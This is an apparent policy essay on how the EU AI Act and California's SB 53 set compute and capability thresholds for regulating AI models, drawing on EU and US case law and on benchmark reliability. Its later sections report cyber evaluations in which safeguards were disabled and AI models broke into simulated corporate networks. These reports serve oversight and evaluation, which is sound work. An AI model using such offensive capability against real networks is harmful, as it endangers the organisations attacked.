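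Kolber's criticism affects the EU more than California. The AI Act attaches all its systemic-risk duties to one category, while SB 53 has a lighter and a heavier set of duties, separated by revenue. A court would be unlikely to strike down the 10^25 threshold for this reason alone, but a federal agency might well have to respond if commenters proposed a staged rule.

### Weighing two kinds of mistake

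A regulator that can't find the correct number can still compare the mistakes that different numbers would cause. A threshold set too low burdens the developers of harmless models, and one set too high misses dangerous models. The FCC made this sort of comparison in 1999 without quantifying it. It admitted that it might deregulate some prices too early, but judged that acting too late would be more harmful, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision.

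Suppose a regulator is considering a lower threshold, and a share p of the models it would add are dangerous. K is the cost of the duty for each harmless model. M is the cost of missing a dangerous one, counting only the harm that the duty would have prevented. (If nobody reads the reports, M is zero.) The lower threshold is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × K

which is the same as

p > K / (K + M)

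In an invented example, developers release 450 models. Ten took more than 10^26 operations to train, and four of those are dangerous. Another 40 took between 10^25 and 10^26, and two of those are dangerous. The other 400 took between 10^24 and 10^25, and one of those is dangerous.

The regulator could require a report, which costs 0.5 million dollars per model. Missing a dangerous model would then cost 100 million dollars. Or it could impose a heavy safety duty, with outside tests and strict security, which costs 100 million dollars per model. The heavy duty prevents more harm than the report, so missing a dangerous model would then cost 400 million dollars.

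| Threshold | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed | Total cost of mistakes, reporting duty | Total cost of mistakes, heavy safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 443 | 0 | $221.5 million | $44.3 billion |
| 10^25 | 44 | 1 | $122 million | $4.8 billion |
| 10^26 | 6 | 3 | $303 million | $1.8 billion |

With a threshold of 10^25, for example, the reporting duty wastes 22 million dollars on 44 harmless models and misses one dangerous model, which costs 100 million dollars. That makes 10^25 the best of the three thresholds for the reporting duty. For the heavy safety duty, the best threshold is 10^26, even though the models are the same.

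The formula also shows how good the regulator's evidence has to be. Reporting is worthwhile if more than about 0.5 per cent of the added models are dangerous. Between 10^25 and 10^26 the estimated share is 5 per cent, so the regulator could have overestimated it almost tenfold and still be right to require reports. The heavy duty is worthwhile only if the share is above 20 per cent. Above 10^26 the estimated share is 40 per cent, so the duty would be a mistake if the true share were less than half that. A regulator can therefore defend a reporting threshold with a rough guess about danger, but to defend a threshold for the heavy duty it needs evidence that can distinguish a share of 10 per cent from one of 40, which nobody has for AI models today.

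The choice between 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25 hardly matters in this example. If the 40 models in the middle group are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the higher threshold would exempt fewer than two of them.

The weak point in this calculation is M, the cost of missing a dangerous model. If M were 100 billion dollars, the heavy duty would be worthwhile wherever more than 0.1 per cent of models were dangerous, so it would extend even to the 400 models below 10^25. Anyone free to choose M can therefore justify almost any threshold. Courts have some means of preventing this. The Benzene plurality allowed cautious assumptions if reputable scientific opinion supported them, and EU institutions may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. A careful regulator would publish the result for several values of M and say at which value its threshold would change.

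The example also assumes that the heavy duty costs 200 times as much as reporting but prevents only four times as much harm. If it prevented 200 times as much, the best threshold would be the same for both duties. Supporters of strict rules may believe something close to that, in which case they should say so and give their evidence.

### The tenfold gap between the EU and California

On the invented figures, heavier duties should start at a higher threshold, but the heavier duties in the EU's AI Act start at 10^25 operations and the lighter duties in California's SB 53 start at 10^26. Different assumptions could explain the difference.

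The EU considers more kinds of harm, including disinformation, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only mass casualties and very costly damage. More models therefore count as dangerous under the EU's broader definition. If ten of the 40 models in the middle group did, the share would be 25 per cent and the heavy duty would be worthwhile at 10^25.

The EU also lets developers contest the presumption of systemic risk. If half of the harmless models escaped the heavy duty this way at negligible cost, the average cost of covering a harmless model would fall to 50 million dollars, and the required share would fall from 20 to about 11 per cent. How likely this is depends on how the Commission treats such requests.

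Some differences between the EU and California make the gap between their thresholds harder to explain. The Commission has less need for a low threshold, because it can designate models that fall below it. California has no such power, which is a reason for it to set a lower threshold. A Californian report would also take little extra work for a developer that already has to prepare similar material for the Commission.

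The date may explain the EU's choice better than any of this. In December 2023 a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no existing model. That is the best available answer to the objection that the EU's negotiators could just as well have chosen 10^26. It does not explain why California, which legislated in September 2025, did not want to go below 10^26 for a lighter duty. The Legislature did mention sparing smaller developers, which is a possible reason, but SB 53 already had a revenue threshold for its heavier duties.

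California does not have to explain why its threshold differs from the EU's, because rational-basis review would accept any of these reasons. The Parliament and the Council would still need facts from 2023 showing that their threshold was in the right range, but the airport case suggests that judges would not ask them to show that 10^25 was better than 10^26.

A federal agency would have to do more to justify its number. Because the EU uses 10^25 and California uses 10^26, each figure is an obvious alternative to the other. An agency that chose 10^26 for a reporting duty should explain why it left out the models between the two figures. If it chose 10^25 for a heavy duty, it should explain why burdening the developers of those models was justified. Companies that want a different number should propose it, with evidence, while the agency is taking comments. The gun dealers' association first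 proposed its alternative in court, which was too late.

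## Presumptions, rebuttal and decisions about a single model

A company that fails to get a threshold changed may still be able to argue that the threshold misclassifies its own model. The AI Act allows this argument, since a developer can try to rebut its presumption at 10^25 FLOP, but the US state laws do not. The Commission can also add models from below the threshold. In both cases, the dispute ends in a decision about one model, and EU judges examine such decisions more closely than legislation.

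### Above the threshold

Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after it learns that the model will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold. A developer with a lower estimate has to keep tracking the total, even after release, because the Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how it was made.

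In its notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of "its specific characteristics". The most direct argument is that the model cannot match the most advanced ones. The Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. It compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard rises as those models improve, and it also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept that safeguards take a capable model out of the category, because in its view the risk remains. The developer can count the safeguards toward its duty to reduce that risk.

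Article 52 lets a developer present arguments "with its notification", which may be months before the model exists, so the developer may have only forecasts to send. The Commission could sensibly accept test results once training ends. Article 52 does not prevent this, but the developer has no express right to insist on it.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. The final decision must give reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps, and the systemic-risk duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

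### Below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

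Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. The first four, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or the cost, time or energy it took) and the kinds of input and output. The others are test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end users. Negotiators removed the threshold of 10,000 business users from the main article in December 2023, but it remains in the annex, and the Commission presumes that a model above it has a high impact through its reach. The European Commission adds in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

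The Act's recitals call for an overall assessment, so no single criterion has to be decisive. But the criteria about size are misleading for the models that this power is meant to catch. A model that is dangerous because it can do a great deal with little compute will have unremarkable parameters, data and compute. The Commission would have to base its decision on the criteria about tests and users, and explain why they outweigh the rest.

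The Commission has a separate power to designate a model that the developer failed to notify. The table shows the consequences of choosing one power over the other.

| Route into the category | Who has to show what | When the duties start | How the developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes 10^25 FLOP | Developer: that the model presents no systemic risk | When the model meets the condition | Arguments with the notification; court action against a rejection |
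| Designation after a failure to notify | Commission: that the model met the condition and the developer stayed silent | When the model met the condition, with a possible fine | Court action |
| Designation under Annex XIII | Commission: that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leaders | When the Commission informs the developer | Court action; request for reassessment after six months |

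Only developers in the last row have a right to reassessment. They can ask the Commission to reassess after six months if they have "objective, detailed and new reasons", and again six months after each refusal. A developer that tried to rebut the presumption and failed has no such right, although its model will become outdated just as quickly. It could still rely on general EU case law, which requires an institution to reconsider a final decision when substantial new facts emerge. It could also fairly complain of unequal treatment.

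### An unpublished list

Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, leaving out trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published a list or designated any model. Its press release on the start of enforcement mentions neither a list nor any designations.

Developers may well have notified the Commission of models privately. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, spent the first year collecting information from developers and holding "technical compliance dialogues", which remain its preferred first step. Since 2 August it can also demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

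In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a service under the Digital Services Act, so the decision does not classify any of the OpenAI models behind it under the AI Act.

The missing list makes it harder for a developer to argue in its defence that the Commission treated a similar model more leniently, because the developer first has to find out how the Commission treated other models.

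### Rebutting a presumption: TikTok and a German bank

Article 52 resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places extra duties on the largest digital companies, called gatekeepers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain thresholds. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024), TikTok had more than 45 million end users and 10,000 business users, and its owner, ByteDance, had a market value above 75 billion euros.

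ByteDance argued that its value came mainly from its business in China and that its EU turnover was low, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance's action dismissed by the CJEU*. The Commission found these arguments too weak "manifestly to call into question" the presumption, according to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024). The court agreed. A company can have a significant impact on the European market without a high turnover there, as the law firm Noerr explains in *TikTok remains accountable under the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*. The court also pointed out that TikTok had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram.

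The Commission's guidelines apply nearly the same test to AI models, asking whether the developer has presented arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The word "manifestly" comes from the Digital Markets Act, as Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* (2024) describes, and does not appear in Article 52 of the AI Act. In the Digital Markets Act it sets a preliminary test, and a company that passes can get a full market investigation. The AI Act has no such second stage, so a developer could object that the Commission is using a preliminary test as the final one, and doing so in non-binding guidelines.

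The Commission has a good answer in Article 52, which requires it to reject a developer's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the developer "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risk. Demonstrating the absence of a risk is at least as hard as casting serious doubt on a presumption. The objection would matter mainly when the evidence about a model is mixed, because a judge might then ask whether the Commission had weighed all of it or stopped reading once it found some in its favour.

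Companies can win such arguments. When the Commission named the first gatekeepers in September 2023, it accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways between businesses and customers, although all three passed the thresholds. After fuller investigations, it also decided not to designate Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing. However, Noerr notes that a company citing such a decision to claim equal treatment has to explain why its situation is comparable, particularly if the decision was about a different kind of service.

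In 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over the direct supervision of the euro area's "significant" banks, generally those with assets above 30 billion euros. The development bank of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, whose assets were well above that figure, argued that it qualified for an exception in "particular circumstances" because it was low-risk and German authorities already supervised it adequately. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg v ECB* (2019). It held that the ECB did not have to check for each bank whether ECB supervision was necessary. The bank had to show that classifying it as significant would be inappropriate in light of the law's aims, and it had not tried to do so.

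The AI Act's word "exceptionally" supports a similarly narrow reading. A developer that argues its model is well controlled is making the bank's argument and would probably lose. It would have a better case if it argued that the model is weak, because the legislators wanted to cover the most capable models, and including a weak one is a mistake by their own standard.

### Counting: Zalando, Meta and TikTok

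Zalando lost its dispute with the Commission over user numbers in September 2025 because its records could not show which visitors counted. The CJEU press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025) explains why Zalando's count and the Commission's were so far apart. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only visitors who saw information from the other sellers counted. But where both sold the same product, they shared one page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after they chose a size. Zalando could not separate the visitors who counted from the rest, so it based its estimate on the value of sales. The court let the Commission treat all visitors as exposed to the other sellers' information.

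An AI developer could lose in the same way. It may have used its chips partly for training, which the Commission counts, and partly for safety tests and failed experiments, which the Commission excludes. If the developer's logs do not distinguish between them, the Commission may count the whole amount. Good records of computing time might therefore help a developer near the threshold more than any argument about capability.

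Zalando also complained, according to Euronews, that the lack of a common counting method led to an "incoherent, uneven application of the law". A week later Meta and TikTok won a related case about the yearly fee that very large platforms pay the Commission for supervising them. The fee depends partly on their number of users, and the Commission had set out its method for counting them in the decisions that imposed the fees. The General Court annulled those decisions because the method was an essential part of the calculation, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. The court kept the fees in effect for up to a year to give the Commission time to do so.

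The Commission set its rules for counting training compute in guidelines, although the AI Act allows it to set measurement methods for developers' documentation by delegated act. A developer whose model passes 10^25 floating-point operations only because of a rule in the guidelines, such as the one on synthetic data, could argue that the Commission should have used a delegated act. The Commission would reply that it was only interpreting the Act's words, "cumulative amount of computation used for its training", and that a court can apply those words itself. The argument would do little for a developer whose model used 5 × 10^25 operations, because that model passes the threshold under any method.

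### How much individual attention the law requires

Amazon wanted a scheme like the AI Act's. It had published a user count above 45 million and did not dispute that its store met the threshold. It argued that legislators should have used qualitative criteria, or at least a presumption that companies could rebut, as in the Digital Markets Act. In *Judgment of the General Court* (2025), the EU General Court held that the law would not be invalid merely because a less restrictive option existed. It also noted that the Commission had considered qualitative criteria before proposing the law and had found that a case-by-case approach would be slower, costlier and less certain; Amazon did not deny the delay or the cost.

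If a threshold that allows no rebuttal is lawful, one that allows it should be easier to defend. But the number of users directly affects the risk that concerned the judges, whereas training compute is only a proxy for risk. If the Commission rejected every rebuttal with a standard paragraph, a developer could fairly argue that the AI Act's compute threshold is no longer the flexible instrument the legislators adopted.

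Amazon also argued before the General Court that it checked its sellers carefully and that illegal goods were more common on small sites. The court rejected this argument because effective checks in the past did not rule out exposing large numbers of people to illegal goods in future. That reasoning supports the Commission's refusal to count a developer's safeguards.

Amazon argued that the word "systemic" did not fit online marketplaces, because the failure of one does not bring down others as a bank's failure can. The court replied that the law was concerned with risks to society as a whole, whether or not the platforms depended on one another. The AI Act's definition similarly refers to large-scale effects on public health, safety or society, so an AI developer is unlikely to win by arguing that its model's failure would not make other models fail.

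These judgments against the companies may not be final. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, Zalando said it would, and Amazon said it intended to, according to AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025). Such appeals are limited to points of law.

### An American designation that fell

*MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) concerned the banking sense of "systemic". Congress created the council after the 2008 financial crisis and allowed it to place a nonbank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's financial distress could threaten the financial stability of the United States. In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, a large life insurer, for this supervision.

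Judge Rosemary Collyer, of the federal district court in Washington, rescinded MetLife's designation. The council had committed in its own guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. Instead, it assumed MetLife's distress and considered only the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach. It also did not estimate the losses MetLife's collapse would cause others, and it refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife, which the judge thought the Supreme Court's recent case law required. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, after a change of administration.

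EU courts also hold an institution to its own guidelines unless it gives reasons for departing from them, so the judge's first objection could succeed in Luxembourg. The objection about cost is less certain to succeed. In the Amazon case, the General Court accepted that protecting consumers could justify heavy costs for some companies. But legislators had imposed those costs on every platform above a fixed number of users, whereas under Article 52 the Commission "may" designate a model below the compute threshold. A court can more easily ask whether a body considered the consequences of its decision when that body had a choice. Amazon also gave the court no estimate of the cost of changing its computer systems, and a developer would have a stronger case with one.

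### A weak model above the threshold

Suppose a company plans a general assistant called Alder, trained mostly on text in smaller European languages, and estimates that training it will take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The leading models used 5 × 10^26, so Alder will use less than 3 per cent as much. Smaller trial versions suggest that Alder will score about 45 on a broad set of tests where the leaders score between 80 and 90.

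The company fixes the plan on 1 February and has to notify the Commission by 15 February. It sends its forecast and the data behind it. Training passes 10^25 FLOP on 20 April, and the systemic-risk duties begin, whether or not the Commission has answered. In June the finished model scores 47, and the company sends the results.

The Commission should accept this argument because it addresses capability, which is what the presumption is about, and Alder is far behind the leaders. Rejecting it on training compute alone would be circular, since the compute is what created the presumption. A court could find such a rejection to be a manifest error without ruling on any difficult technical question.

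The company could also weaken its case by adding points that would only distract from the test results. It might say that Alder has strong filters, that it has few customers in the EU and that German regulators already watch the company closely. The Commission has ruled out the argument about filters in advance, ByteDance lost with a similar argument about customers, and the development bank lost with one about supervision.

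Alder's position would be much weaker if it scored 47 overall but matched the leaders on questions about dangerous viruses. The Act does not specify whether equalling "the most advanced models" in one field is enough, or how many models belong to that group. A developer and the Commission could therefore disagree about whether a model ranked fifteenth in the world is one of the most advanced.

The company's records might make a rebuttal unnecessary. If 5 × 10^24 of Alder's operations went into failed experiments and safety tests, the total that counts is 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The company then has nothing to rebut, provided it has logs to prove this. Without such logs, it is in the same position as Zalando. If the operations instead went into generating training text, they count under the guidelines, and the company would have to challenge the counting rule.

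A single case like Alder's is an exception, which Article 52 allows for. If dozens of developers succeeded with the same argument, that would be evidence against the 10^25 threshold itself.

### A strong model below it

Another company trains Birch with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model was trained partly on a larger model's answers, and it reasons for a long time before it replies. It scores 86 on the same tests, equal to the leading models.

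It is not obvious when Birch becomes a systemic-risk model. Article 51 covers any model that "has high impact capabilities", and the presumption at 10^25 is only one way of establishing that. On a literal reading, Birch qualifies from the start, so the company should have notified the Commission. The Commission could then designate Birch for the failure to notify, apply the duties retroactively and fine the company.

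The Commission would be unwise to try. In its guidelines, it takes the view that, until it adopts a delegated act with further criteria, a developer has to notify only if the model passes the compute threshold or results from a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A company that followed this advice could fairly object to being fined for it. Designating Birch under Annex XIII would be safer, because the duties would then start when the company learns of the decision.

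The burden of proof now lies with the Commission. It would need its own test results, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to the model to get them. It would have to let the company comment on the tests, answer the main criticisms, and explain why Birch's modest size did not outweigh its scores. The evidence has to support the conclusion, as the EU courts held in the Tetra Laval merger case, so a press report that Birch had beaten a leading model on one benchmark would not be enough.

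Birch's developer would do best to challenge whichever step the Commission had skipped. A decision that described the harm a model like Birch could do, but contained no evidence that Birch itself could do it, would have the same defect as the MetLife designation. If the Commission had not designated a rival model with the same scores and similar compute, the developer could ask why. The Commission may designate one model before others, but it should be able to explain why it started with Birch.

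Designation would be a greater burden if the company had released Birch as open source. According to the European Commission's answers on its guidelines, developers of open-source models may be exempt from some documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU, unless the model presents systemic risk. The Commission's decision should address this developer's loss of those exemptions, because not every developer it might have designated would lose them.

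Suppose the Commission designates Birch on 1 March 2027. The company can ask for reassessment from 1 September. If the Commission keeps the designation on 1 December, the company can ask again from 1 June 2028. By then the leading models may score far above 86 on harder versions of the tests, and the company could offer that as a new reason for reassessment. But an older model can remain dangerous after newer ones overtake it, so the Commission would have to decide whether it had designated Birch for its rank among models or for its capabilities.

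## Capability thresholds and the reliability of tests

To designate a model like Birch, the Commission would have to rely on test scores, and the developer's lawyers would ask how good the tests were. The same question arises for any capability threshold. A capability threshold is more directly related to the danger than a compute threshold, because it depends on what a model can do. But a developer can add up operations from its own records, whereas an ability is found only if somebody runs the right test well.

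### Who decides how much capability is too much

Under Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The legislators did not specify a test or a score for these capabilities. They defined them by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold can rise even if the danger stays the same. They also conceded in recital 111 that a model's full range of abilities might be better understood after its release.

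Once a model is in the category, its developer has to assess and reduce the risks. It can show this by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, lists the four kinds of risk that signatories must always assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. For each risk, the developer defines tiers of capability. For cyberattacks, a low tier might cover models that help a beginner write malware, and a high tier might cover models that break into a well-defended network unaided. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable but lets the developer choose the levels.

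California's SB 53 requires large developers to write capability thresholds into their frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the abilities that worried lawmakers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention. Each company decides which test result means that a model is getting close to these abilities. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for instance if a company ignores its own framework.

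There are good arguments for letting companies write these thresholds. They see a new model first, they can revise a threshold in weeks, and they can keep hazardous test questions secret. But a company loses money if its threshold is low. Nobody can ask a court to review that threshold as arbitrary or manifestly wrong, either, because the company is neither a federal agency nor an EU institution. If a Californian developer promised strict safeguards only at a level that no model would reach for years, the Attorney General would have little to enforce.

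Company thresholds are also hard to compare. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. To measure what the model could do, OpenAI counted each refusal of a dangerous task as a success, assuming the model was able to do the task but unwilling. That is a cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an identical model. Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points where such choices arise, and that developers state what they chose at each.

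If the Commission thought a company's tier was too high, it could demand changes, and a court could review that demand. The Commission would in effect be setting the threshold during a dispute with one company, which would complain that it hadn't been told the right level beforehand. By contrast, officials who set a threshold by law have to explain it once, before anyone has broken it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests how officials could find such a level. Other industries begin with the amount of risk they will accept. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The paper proposes setting a limit on the harm from AI in the same way, then working out which capabilities would push the harm above it.

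Suppose criminals make N attempts a year to break into hospital networks, and a share b succeed without AI. With a new model the share rises to q, so the model adds N × (q − b) successful attacks a year. If officials will accept R extra attacks, the highest tolerable success rate is

q = b + R / N

With 200 attempts, a 1 per cent success rate and a limit of one extra attack a year, q is 1.5 per cent. If there are really 2,000 attempts, q is only 1.05 per cent. The formula gives officials a reason for their threshold, but the result depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Koessler and colleagues call today's risk estimates "highly unreliable" and would use them to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them.

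### Coal tar and white pigment

EU courts have reviewed tests of chemicals, but none has reviewed an AI test. The EU classifies hazardous substances under a common regulation, and the Commission relies on a committee of scientists at the European Chemicals Agency. The courts have twice annulled a classification because of how the committee and the Commission handled the evidence.

*Commission v Bilbaína* concerned the pitch that remains after manufacturers distil coal tar. In 2013 the Commission classified it as highly toxic to life in water. Nobody had suitable test data for the pitch as a whole, so the regulation called for a calculation. The Commission multiplied the concentration of each toxic constituent by a factor for its toxicity, added the results, and compared the total with a threshold of 25 per cent. Sixteen constituents made up 9.2 per cent of the pitch, and their weighted total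 was 14,521 per cent, or 581 times the threshold.

The calculation assumes that all the constituents dissolve. An annex to the committee's own opinion put the solubility of the pitch at no more than 0.0014 per cent, about 71,000 times less than the calculation assumes. The result was 581 times the threshold, but that margin means little when an assumption behind it is off by a much larger factor.

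In *Commission v Bilbaina de Alquitranes and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the Commission's argument that the regulation prescribed the method and left it no discretion. The Court found that no provision barred the Commission from considering other relevant facts, and that its duty to act diligently required it to do so. The Court did not say how toxic the pitch was. It added that applying the formula mechanically could also make a substance look too safe if scientists knew few of its constituents.

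Titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paint and toys, led to a harder case. In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify it as a carcinogen when inhaled. The Commission settled on "suspected" carcinogen, for powders with at least 1 per cent of particles no wider than 10 micrometres. The classification rested mainly on a study in which rats developed lung tumours. Manufacturers objected that the rats had inhaled so much powder that it clogged their lungs, in which case the tumours would prove little about the pigment.

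The committee used the density of single particles to calculate that the load was acceptable. But very small particles clump together, and a clump takes up more room in the lung than the same particles packed solid. In *CWS Powder Coatings and Others v Commission* (2022), the General Court found this to be a manifest error and annulled the classification.

France and the Commission appealed, and Advocate General Ćapeta recommended overturning the judgment, according to an article on Mondaq. In August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment on the narrower ground that the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account when it assessed the study (press release, *France v CWS Powder Coatings and Others* (2025)). It also found that the General Court had gone too far in deciding for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, since that was a scientific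 question.

So judges may find that experts overlooked something, but not that they chose the wrong value after considering it. The legal scholar Bailleux thinks this distinction shows that the Court is reluctant to review scientific errors openly. He has a point, because judges cannot call clumping relevant without some view of the science. Officials can still learn from the judgment that if they know of a flaw in a test, they should write down why they think the result is sound anyway.

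The General Court had also held that, to be classified as carcinogenic, a substance must cause cancer by its own nature, not just because a large quantity of dust overloads the lungs. The Court of Justice did not rule on this point. An AI developer might make a similar argument about a model that is dangerous only when it has special tools. That argument would probably fail, because the AI Act lists access to tools among the criteria for designation.

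### One score for many abilities

The Joint Research Centre has published a method that the Commission could use to identify high-impact capabilities. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) combine several benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. They tried the method on 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), MATH-level-5 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

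To score a model, Hobbhahn and colleagues write each benchmark result as a fraction between 0 and 1. They multiply the GPQA-diamond result by 3.27, MMLU-Pro by 2.60, MATH-level-5 by 2.30 and HumanEval by 1.98, then add the products and subtract 5.25. They chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores that captures the most variation between models. Here that mix captured 69 per cent of the variation.

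The regulator then picks a reference model and uses its score as the threshold. As an illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues picked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reached that level.

The results differ from those of a compute threshold in both directions. DeepSeek-V3, trained with roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 1.83 and would be in the category, while Llama 3.1 405B, trained with more than ten times as much compute, scored 0.52 and would not. If the benchmarks are sound, the EU's compute threshold misclassifies both models.

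How many models qualify depends heavily on the reference model. If the regulator had picked o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, only two of the 33 models would have qualified. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the authorities, who would have to justify it much as legislators have to justify the compute threshold of 10^25.

Models can also score close to a capability threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have reached the threshold with three or four more correct answers on the 198-question GPQA-diamond test. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging three runs of that test, which reduces the effect of luck but does not remove it. They also added random errors to the scores and found that small errors hardly changed the overall ranking. This is reassuring about the method, but it does not help a developer whose model scores close to the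 threshold.

The trial's most instructive mistake was to rank DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, one of the strongest models of its time, third from the bottom. R1 often used up its permitted length on reasoning and never gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues reported this openly and called their trial a proof of concept. But they also propose, to save money, that any model scoring below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro should skip the remaining tests. R1 scored 50 per cent, so it would have skipped them. A regulator that knew why R1 had scored so badly and still relied on the formula would be repeating the Commission's error over the coal tar pitch.

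*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found in a pilot that unclear questions had caused many of the apparent failures. Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose retiring a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. They suspected that HumanEval was already saturated in May 2025, and they recommend reviewing the tests and the threshold every six months.

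### Twelve break-ins

A test of general ability may be a poor measure of a particular danger. The UK's AI Security Institute tests directly for one danger, cyberattacks, by letting models attack simulated company networks. In December 2026 it published results for a new network called Zero Energy (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had planted a way in. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks to measure their ability.

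GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

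This is better evidence than most benchmarks offer, because the institute repeated the test and an older model's failure showed that the task was not trivial. However, the institute's blog post says that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Under the titanium dioxide judgment, an official who cited the test would have to consider these limits and explain why they do not undermine the results.

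The security company Irregular got more mixed results from its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, which involve real software and hardware. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so tasks that are harder for people may not be harder for a model. A threshold defined as "can break into a hardened network" would cover GPT-6 Astra, while one defined as "can solve an elite challenge" would not. A law that mentioned only "advanced cyber capabilities" would leave the choice between such definitions to whoever picked the test.

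### How many tries count

The number of runs affects how much a test result proves. If a model succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is at least 78 per cent. By the same calculation, a model that fails all 12 runs could still succeed in up to 22 per cent of attempts. That rate is far from safe, because a criminal who makes ten attempts with a model that succeeds one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

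Repeated tries can also make a model look worse. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google used 136 original questions to build a set of 544 that people find easy. Four people had tried to solve each original with pen and paper, usually in about a minute. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the same question.

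The human score depends heavily on which questions are kept. People got 91 per cent of the 136 original questions right, but Kelly and colleagues had started with 315 questions and dropped those that fewer than three of the four people could solve. On the full set, people got 80 per cent.

The score a regulator should use depends on the danger. An attacker needs only one success, so a threshold for cyberattacks should count the best result over many tries. A developer that claims its model reliably refuses to help terrorists should have to show the score for refusing every time. A threshold defined only as "70 per cent on test X" leaves the choice of score open, and the developer will choose the one that suits it.

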